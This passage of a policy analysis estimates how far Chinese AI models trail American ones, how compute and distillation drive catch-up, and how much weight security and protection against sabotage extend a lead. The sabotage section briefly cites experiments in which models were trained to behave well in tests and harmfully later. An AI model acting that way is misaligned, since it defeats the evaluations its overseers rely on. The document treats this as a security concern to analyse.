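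The rule took effect on 19 November. It covers advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on that many chips would have taken about 145 days instead of 54.

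Data centres that share work through a network count as one, which makes it hard to avoid the threshold by spreading a training run over several sites. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days (until 17 February 2027) to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

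According to unnamed people quoted by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It had reportedly been seeking more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a much larger model than K3 (Chen, July 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

Longer intervals between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model trailed the frontier by 5.3 months at release, as K3 did, because the lag keeps growing until the next model arrives. With six months between releases, the average lag would be 5.3 + 3 = 8.3 months, and with 12 months it would be 5.3 + 6 = 11.3 months. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other companies released good models in between, and larger if the chip shortage also made Moonshot's new models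 weaker.

Zhipu AI's difficulties show that the effect of chips is hard to separate from the effect of copying. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of the paper's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Chinese developers have used American models' answers partly to make up for scarce chips, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A company that loses access to both the chips and the answers has to do more of the work itself with less computing power.

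### Why better methods leave the leader ahead

DeepSeek's efficiency led some people to conclude that computing power no longer mattered much. Amodei replied that the leaders spend the same savings on better models, and a more general version of his argument had appeared more than a year before V3. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance p as

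p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either change has two effects.

- The access effect reduces the cost of reaching a given level. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
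- The performance effect raises the level that a given budget can reach, including the leader's much larger one, so the leader still reaches new abilities first.

Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* applies the performance effect to DeepSeek. It estimates that by the time DeepSeek released V3 and R1, normal progress had cut the cost of a final training run for a model like GPT-4 to about $3 million. With more chips, DeepSeek could have trained a stronger model, made some discoveries earlier and served more users. Reasoning models increase demand for chips because they use more computing on each answer.

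Pilz and colleagues identify an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from more computing power and followers eventually catch up. This may partly explain why DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on CAISI's mathematics contests.

The basic theory assumes that every developer keeps its spending constant and gets the same improvements. Relaxing these assumptions mostly favours the leader. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, so its growing budget added to the benefit of better methods. Large companies also keep some of their improvements secret. The main exception is when developers release their models' weights, which favours followers.

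### Whether a follower can make up a tenfold deficit

A follower narrows the gap only if some improvements help it more than they help the leader. Epoch AI looked for such improvements in April 2026. It said many Chinese developers had about a tenth as much computing power as the leading American companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

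A company with little computing power might invent better methods, because it has a strong reason to economise and can take more risks when a failed training run costs it less. But it has fewer chips to test whether a method works on a large scale. Richer companies can also outbid it for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. Modern language models, the laws that describe how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

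Published research helps the leaders as well as the followers, and the benefit may be modest for both. In one study of such spillovers in other industries, a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI doesn't consider this result directly comparable, but it suggests the effect is too small to offset a tenfold difference in computing.

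That leaves distillation, which clearly favours the follower but probably reduces the computing it needs by less than tenfold. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't make up the whole difference, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change that. It says the evidence is limited.

Epoch AI also guesses that the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has changed little, and that this is why the lag has stayed fairly steady. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while China is still behind in making its own chips. The leaders can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, which could increase their advantage even if the chip ratio stayed the same. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI,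 has said that the gap may already be widening.

### The lag that a shortage of computing predicts

The size of the expected lag follows from two quantities. One is R, the leader's computing divided by the follower's. The other is G, the yearly growth in effective computing, which is the growth in actual computing multiplied by the gain from better methods. If G is the same for both companies, the follower needs enough time to grow R-fold:

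lag in years = ln R / ln G

The earlier formula for catching up with a single model assumed that the follower's computing stayed fixed and only its methods improved. Here the follower also buys more chips each year, so it catches up with a given model sooner. If copying and shared ideas reduce the computing the follower needs by a factor of s, R becomes R/s.

Pilz and colleagues cite a figure that the largest training runs have doubled in size every six months since 2010, or grown fourfold a year. Just Security puts the gain from better methods at roughly threefold a year, as do Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Multiplying the two gives a G of about 12. A tenfold deficit then means a lag of ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years, or 11 months. A threefold saving reduces the lag to ln(10/3) / ln 12 = 0.48 years, or just under six months.

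More recent estimates give higher growth and shorter lags. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put growth in computing at fivefold a year. Patel and colleagues cite a fourfold gain from methods, and Epoch's best guess for that gain in February 2026 was tenfold.

| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly gain from methods | G | Lag with a tenfold deficit | Lag after a threefold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
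| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12 | 11.1 months | 5.8 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15 | 10.2 months | 5.3 months |
| 5-fold | 4-fold | 20 | 9.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 50 | 7.1 months | 3.7 months |

The table also suggests that faster progress since the first reasoning models could have shortened the lag even if Chinese companies' share of the world's chips did not grow.

All these results are close to the measured lag, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because R, s and G are all uncertain. A lag of seven months implies a net disadvantage of G^(7/12), which is about fivefold if G is 15 and tenfold if G is 50. A company with a tenth of the leader's computing would have halved its disadvantage in the first case and made up none of it in the second.

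A disadvantage in methods, such as the one Aschenbrenner expected, would have the same effect, so the calculation shows only that chips could explain the gap. The evidence that they do is the large difference in spending and the shortages that Chinese companies report. Nobody outside the American companies can measure how much their secret methods add.

The formula also doesn't separate computing used for the final training run from computing used for experiments and for serving customers, and a company with few chips can devote a larger share of them to one model. It counts each method as equally useful at every scale, although some of the most important ones save more computing in larger models. It leaves out the months a training run takes and the wait between releases.

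Its most doubtful assumption for the coming year is that both sides' computing grows equally fast. Suppose American computing grows fivefold a year, methods improve threefold a year for everyone, and Chinese companies start with a tenth of the computing and save none by copying. If Chinese computing grew only threefold, the lag would rise from 10.2 to 12.5 months in a year. If it didn't grow at all, the lag would reach 17.3 months. A complete freeze is unlikely, because Chinese companies would still have domestic chips, smuggled ones and any that American licences allow. But the example shows why a limit on new chips takes time to have its full effect.

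### What xAI and Meta did with their chips

If chips alone decided who was ahead, American companies with large clusters would all be close to the frontier. xAI fits this fairly well. It used about ten times as much computing to train Grok 3 as Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same month. xAI went from almost a year behind the trend line of leading models' scores on Epoch AI's index in April 2025 to about one month behind in July, when it released Grok 4. Epoch thinks Grok 4, like Grok 3, was probably inefficient for its size, so xAI seems to have made up for weaker methods with more chips.

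This doesn't always work, as Meta's case shows. Its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was five months behind the same trend line. By the six-operations rule, training it on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times as much as V3. With G at 15, the formula would put DeepSeek 10 to 11 months behind Meta. But V3's base model came out only five months after Llama and beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek must have used its computing far more efficiently, and it couldn't have learned how from Llama's published design alone.

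By February 2026 Meta was more than 19 months behind the trend line. About half of that delay built up because it released no stronger model in the ten months after Llama 4. Meta had the money for chips and an expensive recruitment campaign, but neither produced a competitive model in that time. Pilz and colleagues had warned in their theory that very large-scale training takes skilled engineers as well as computing.

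The French company Mistral was almost 18 months behind in the same month, further than DeepSeek or Alibaba had been at any point since April 2024. The export controls on China didn't apply to Mistral, but it had much less money than the American leaders. Lack of money also limits how many chips Chinese start-ups can buy, so lifting the controls would not by itself give them as much computing power as OpenAI or Anthropic.

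## What the catch-up implies for the claim about security

The catch-up limits how much security can add to an AI lead, but security still has some value. If a rival needs seven months to match a model on its own, preventing an early theft can keep that model ahead for up to seven months. Preventing a theft that would have happened after the rival caught up adds nothing to the lead. Aschenbrenner expected a much higher limit because he thought well-kept secrets would put American companies years ahead.

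The events of 2024 and 2025 are a weaker guide to a period when AI does much of the research. A thief could then use a stolen model to speed up its own progress as well as to match the leader's current level, so the leader could lose more than seven months.

### The argument against the security claim

People who cite DeepSeek against the security claim seldom spell out their reasoning. It runs roughly like this.

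1. If security decides how long an AI lead lasts, a rival that steals nothing should stay far behind.
2. Chinese developers stole no American models or secret methods in 2024 and 2025.
3. They still matched leading American models after about seven months on average.
4. Security therefore doesn't decide how long a lead lasts, and American companies would gain little by improving it.

Several independent measurements support step 3. Step 2 is well supported for the weights of the leading open models, but not for methods. Step 1 is a fair test of Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would be stuck at the data wall without the secret methods, but a less fair test of the view that security matters alongside chips and talent.

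Step 4 contains two conclusions: that security did not decide how long the American lead on each model lasted, and that better security would gain little. The first follows if the earlier steps are right, because something other than theft ended each lead. The second doesn't follow, because the gain from better security depends on how much sooner the lead would have ended if someone had stolen the model, and we can't learn that from a period without known thefts.

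In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason for not changing his mind. He already expected a close race, because he thought that if very powerful AI came soon, American security would be inadequate and China would probably steal models and methods. He also expects the United States would steal from Chinese companies if they were ahead and kept their models closed. DeepSeek's success changed his reason for expecting a close race more than the expectation itself. He accepts that DeepSeek's success makes security look somewhat less attractive, and harder to defend politically.

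### Theft time against catch-up time

Let T be the months until a rival steals a model and can use it, and C the rival's independent catch-up time. Because the lead on a model lasts for the shorter of the two, security that prevents the theft adds

C − T months if T is less than C, and nothing otherwise

If Chinese developers take seven months to catch up without theft, preventing a theft at month 2 extends the lead by five months, but preventing one at month 12 adds nothing because they have already caught up. The table also gives the gain for catch-up times of 14 months, which is how long GPT-4 stayed ahead of Chinese models, and 24 months, the longest lead Anthropic thinks possible.

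| When the theft would happen | Months gained if catch-up takes 7 months | 14 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Month 6 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Month 12 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

In practice nobody knows when a theft would happen. If the risk is the same every month and the average wait is m months, the model's expected lead is

m(1 − e^(−C/m))

Suppose m, the average time until a theft, is ten months, an invented figure. If catching up without theft takes seven months, the expected lead is 5.0 months, and perfect security would add 2.0 months. It would add 6.5 months if catching up takes 14 months, and 14.9 if it takes 24. Halving the catch-up time from 14 months to seven therefore cuts the benefit of security by more than two-thirds, because a thief has less time to succeed and each theft saves the thief less work.

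The time until a useful theft, T, includes the time the thief needs to get the stolen material working. Greenblatt points out that a more competitive Chinese industry would probably do this faster, which shortens T and raises the value of security. But a stronger industry also shortens C, the time it needs to catch up without theft, and that matters more here. Suppose a theft happens at month 2. If a weak rival needs six months to use the material and would catch up by itself at month 36, preventing the theft delays it by 28 months. If a strong rival needs one month to use the material and would catch up by itself at month 7, preventing the theft delays it by only four months.

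### What a thief could gain over an honest follower

Defenders of the security claim can reply that Chinese models were still seven months behind. American models led Epoch's index from the start of 2023 to at least September 2026, and no Chinese company closed the gap by its own work, while a thief could close it on the day the leader finished a model.

The record supports this reply's claim about honest followers, but its claim about thieves is plausible but untested, since no Chinese company is known to have taken a frontier model's weights.

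Even stealing a model's weights would close the gap only for a while. Suppose a rival seven months behind steals the leader's best model on its first day and otherwise carries on as before. Its lag falls to zero, then grows by a month each month as the leader improves. After seven months, the rival's own models match the stolen one and the lag is back to seven months, having averaged three and a half. If the rival stole a new model every six months, its lag would range from zero to six months and average three. To stay closer than that, it would have to steal more often or take something that improved its own later models.

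A rival that only steals never has a better model than its victim, so the leader would keep the best model at each date, but others would match it much sooner. Aschenbrenner objected that a lead of a month or two leaves no room to slow down for safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) raises a similar concern that in a close race, companies might release models without careful safety tests and governments might hesitate to regulate them. The difference between a two-month lead and a seven-month lead is therefore important for safety, even if the same country is ahead in both cases.

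### How protection changes the catch-up time

The seven-month gap depends on how good Chinese companies are, but also on how well American companies protect their methods and whom they allow to query their models. The argument against the security claim leaves out the last two factors.

The best evidence of how much secret methods protect a lead comes from the first reasoning model, where OpenAI's secrecy delayed DeepSeek by four months at most. Secret methods may also have helped o3 stay ahead for longer, but no public evidence shows by how much.

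Anthropic acts as if its secrets are valuable. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it was withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has commercial reasons for caution, and the redactions don't show how many months a rival would have saved.

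Limiting who can query a model also lengthens the time rivals need to catch up. Training on answers copied from American models probably saved Chinese developers a few months in 2026, and less when DeepSeek built V3 and R1. A company that stopped the copying might therefore extend its lead by some months, even without preventing any break-in.

Protection against copying and protection against theft work best together. Suppose a rival would steal a model at month 2. Preventing the theft would delay the rival's catching up until month 7, and also preventing it from copying answers or learning secret methods would delay that until month 10.

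| Protection | The model stays unmatched for |
|---|---|
| None | 2 months |
| Against copying and leaks of methods only | 2 months |
| Against theft of the model only | 7 months |
| Both | 10 months |

Stopping the copying adds three months to the company's lead, but only if the company has also prevented the theft. Preventing theft is likewise more valuable when rivals would otherwise take longer to catch up.

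Strong security can also slow the company that adopts it. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, warns that the strict separation of information used in American intelligence work would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. She co-leads a task force that wants to give American developers the option of RAND's top security level, SL5, within three years, but considers it an open question whether a company could serve users at all under SL5. A leader that worked 10% more slowly for a year would lose 1.2 months of progress, more than half of the two months that security adds in the example with an unknown theft date and a seven-month catch-up time.

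### Models that outsiders can't query

A rival can copy answers only from a model it can query. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy therefore considers unreleased models the most important target for thieves, especially those that companies use for their own research. Until the leader releases such a model, theft is the only way to get its answers or weights.

The lead on these models begins when the developer's staff first have them. By scaling01's estimate, Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview ten to twelve months after Anthropic's staff began using it. A thief who took it in the first week could have saved most of a year, compared with about five months for the older model that Kimi K3 matched on its release.

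The clearest earlier example is o3, which no Chinese model outscored until 13.2 months after OpenAI announced it. Outsiders had no access to o3 for almost four of those months, so they could not copy its answers. How much this delayed Chinese developers is unclear, because DeepSeek published its own recipe for reasoning models a month after the announcement. The example shows that a model withheld at first can stay ahead for over a year, but it doesn't show that withholding the model was the reason.

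IAPS adds that a thief with too few chips for a large stolen model could use that model to train smaller ones. The small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers did worse than R1 on every test, so the thief's smaller models would probably also be less capable than the stolen one.

A company earns nothing from customers on a model it keeps private, but this matters less if it mainly wants the model for research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate of its recent pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. If American companies do more of their best work with private models, public comparisons will understate both their lead and what a thief could take.

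### The chips needed to use a stolen model

Stolen model weights are of little use without chips to run them, which weakens the claim about security. A company with few chips could run only a few copies of a large model, and it could not use those chips for training at the same time.

Chinese developers' recent shortages support this point. Moonshot had all of Kimi K3's weights and still had to turn away new subscribers. It would have had the same problem with a stolen American model of similar size. But a thief may not need to serve millions of customers, and a group of hackers or researchers could benefit from far fewer copies.

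Greenblatt expects computing power to be the most important difference between the two countries once China has stolen the leading models. He thinks skill at adapting and using the models will matter less, partly because the models can help with both. He concludes that export controls should cover the chips used to run models, not only those suited to large training runs. Anthropic similarly notes that distillation requires a minimum amount of computing power. Chip controls can therefore reduce the damage from theft and copying, though they can't undo a theft.

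### What seven months means at the current pace

A seven-month lag means a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster. METR measures ability with the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which a model should have a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to do such a task, since AI agents are often several times faster than people.

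In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower moves along the same trend L months behind the leader, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/3.6)

With a seven-month lead, the leader's model can handle tasks 3.8 times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's model can do half of all tasks that take an expert 27 hours, the level METR reports for the best public models, the follower's can do half of those that take seven hours.

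| Lag | How many times longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 |
| 5 months | 2.6 |
| 7 months | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 10 |
| 24 months | 102 |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated it with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. A change of that size would put the seven-month difference between about 3.4-fold and 4.5-fold.

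The larger doubt is whether such differences carry over to real work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times longer than those measured at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. OpenAI's task lengths also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. A fourfold difference on METR's tasks may therefore mean less in a research laboratory.

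### How much AI is speeding up research

AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to track this. According to a Chinese news report on the results, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

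Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how much of the work AI had done. This evidence is imperfect because Anthropic used its own model to grade that model's contribution. The figure also measures who leads the work, not how much faster it goes.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, scores had risen only 1.4 times as fast as before.

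If these estimates are right, the researchers themselves must have sped up much more, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If compute grows as before and overall progress doubles, methods must improve two to three times as fast.
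2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model that treats them as equally important, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must therefore be about four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the leading companies' private models had become valuable research tools by late 2026.

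### Whether AI research would widen or narrow the lag

The lag widens if only the leader's research speeds up. In a simple example, a follower is seven months behind when the leader's pace doubles. The follower either continues at its old pace or doubles its pace too.

| Months after the speed-up | Lag if only the leader speeds up | Difference in ability, in months of work at the old pace | Lag if both speed up | Difference in ability, in months of work at the old pace |
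|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 | 7 months | 7 |
| 7 | 7 months | 14 | 3.5 months | 7 |
| 12 | 9.5 months | 19 | 3.5 months | 7 |
| 24 | 15.5 months | 31 | 3.5 months | 7 |

A lag in months is a poor early warning of a change in the race. If only the leader doubles its pace, the lag stays at seven months for the first seven months because the follower is still matching models from before the change, even though the difference in ability doubles over that time. If both double their pace, the lag falls by half, although the follower is no closer in ability.

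The theft of a research model could matter more than any theft in 2024 or 2025 would have. It might move the follower from the slow case towards the fast one, and the follower's lag after two years differs by 12 months between those cases. A rival therefore also has a stronger reason to attempt the theft.

How much a stolen model would speed up the follower depends on its chips. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of finding new methods is proportional to √(labour × computing for experiments). If the leader's pace without AI help is 1, a rival with equally many researchers but a tenth of the computing has a pace of √(1 × 0.1), or about 0.32. If a stolen model made the rival's researchers ten times as productive, its pace would rise to √(10 × 0.1) = 1. The leader, with the same model and all its computing, would have a pace of √(10 × 1), or about 3.2. The theft would triple the rival's pace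 but leave it at a third of the leader's. This estimate favours the thief, because it assumes the rival has enough spare chips to run the stolen model for all its researchers.

A follower may also speed up without stealing anything. Chinese developers can do research with their own models, which are only some months behind American ones. They have also used American models, and Anthropic describes using these for research as one of the ways Chinese companies keep up. If AI makes it quicker to reproduce a published idea or guess a secret one, methods will spread faster than they did in 2024.

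The lags on Epoch's index give this some support. At release, the best Chinese model trailed by 7.6 months in January 2026 and 5.3 months in July, during a period when Anthropic was reportedly improving its models twice as fast as before. If the leaders alone had sped up in October 2025, the lag should have started growing in about May. But it would have grown by a month at most by July, and the index leaves out private models. Chinese developers were also copying Claude's answers heavily that summer. American acceleration had not yet produced a visible break by July, but these figures can't rule one out in 2027.

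Computing power could also limit the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't yet stop extra labour from helping much, but it could later. Some methods may also work only at larger scales of training, so further progress would depend on new chips. In that case a stolen research model would be less decisive, and the country with more computing power would have a larger advantage.

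### When strong security would be needed

Greenblatt divides the coming models into three groups and expects different security for each.

| Capability | Security he expects | What he expects to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI research labour tenfold | Perhaps SL3 or lower | A rival could easily steal it, and might well try |
| Outperforms top human experts | Perhaps SL4 or lower | A rival probably steals it |
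| Far beyond human ability | Better, partly because AI helps to build it | A rival probably fails, even with an unprecedented effort |

He thinks it is most important to have strong security before AI reaches the last of these levels, and he would like it earlier. He also thinks smaller improvements are still worthwhile. He expects the stolen models to include some that can fully replace human experts.

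If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic may already have a model of the kind in the table's first row. It is less clear how well the company could protect it. Thiergart's personal estimate from May 2025, now a year and a half old, was that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much less secure. She thought SL5 needed to be ready within one to two years, sooner than her task force's target.

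### Sabotage

Thiergart argues that security would still matter if China had already caught up, because a rival could attack the leader's work instead of copying it. The danger would be greatest when AI does most of the work of improving AI and each advance speeds up the next. At that point, a few weeks of disruption might put one side permanently behind. Hidden damage could be worse than an obvious attack, because a company might train on corrupted data for months without knowing why its models were disappointing.

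Theft makes sabotage easier, because someone who has stolen a company's methods knows better where to attack. IAPS also mentions experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well in tests and harmfully later. An attacker might try to do the same to a model meant for the military.

The value of preventing sabotage doesn't shrink as the gap closes. If sabotage set the leader back two months, a rival one month behind would move ahead, while a rival a year behind would not. A short catch-up time therefore weakens the case for security against theft and strengthens the case for security against sabotage. Thiergart adds that countries other than China might have reasons to attack.

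No state is known to have sabotaged a frontier model, and Thiergart admits that nobody knows how long a victim would take to recover. The argument about sabotage also depends on a sudden acceleration that Davidson considers possible but far from inevitable. But it doesn't assume that American secrets keep China behind, so the catch-up of 2024 and 2025 is not evidence against it.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

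Anthropic believes the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more of the methods that make training efficient. As models do more of the research, they will need chips too, so the advantage in computing power becomes a growing advantage in methods.

The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the one better for the United States, China could not match that year's most important American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind and may gain more from AI by putting it to use faster. Anthropic wants the American government to stop chip smuggling, cut off access to foreign data centres, restrict chipmaking equipment and punish distillation. It also wants more exports of American AI.

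Two figures that Anthropic cites allow a rough check. One is an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. With computing growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, that advantage gives a lag of ln 11 / ln 15 years, or 10.6 months, if the follower saves nothing by copying. The other is a forecast that Huawei's chips would provide only 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those 25-fold and 50-fold advantages would mean lags of 14 and 17 months.

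These comparisons leave out the foreign chips China already has and the American chips made by companies other than Nvidia. They suggest that a lead of about a year is plausible if the government closes both routes. A 24-month lead would require a 225-fold advantage at the same rates, so it depends heavily on the leader's methods pulling ahead too. The record since 2024 gives little support for that, because the lag at the end of the period was close to the average. But the period also included the smuggling, chip rental and copying that Anthropic wants to stop.

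Better protection of weights is not among the paper's main recommendations, but it would become more valuable if those recommendations succeeded. If China needed 24 months to catch up, a theft at month 2 would shorten the lead by 22 months, compared with five months if catching up took seven. The theft would also undo much of the benefit of the chip controls. A government that followed Anthropic's advice would therefore have more reason to help companies reach SL5.

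### Whether a lead can be kept at all

Some people also conclude from the catch-up that no country can keep an AI lead, because copying is cheap and anyone can download a good open model. The record largely supports this conclusion for individual models. Chinese companies overtook GPT-4 after 14 months and o3 after nine, and no one has yet shown how to keep an ability exclusive for several years after selling access to it.

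American companies have kept their lead by releasing new models before Chinese companies matched the old ones, so the catch-up doesn't show that a leader must lose its position. But if American companies stopped releasing new models for longer than Chinese companies take to catch up, they would lose the lead even if nobody stole anything.

David Sacks is more worried about American regulation than about theft. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he responded to K3 by criticising bans on new data centres and proposals for the government to approve models before release. He argued that the United States would lose the race if it slowed itself down with rules that other countries ignore. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

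Sacks's argument is stronger against limits on data centres than against limits on release, because a shortage of computing power slows the development of the next model, while a delayed release may not. During the delay, rivals also can't copy the model's answers. But the company loses income that could have paid for more chips, and it has to guard the unreleased model for longer, which makes its security against theft more important.
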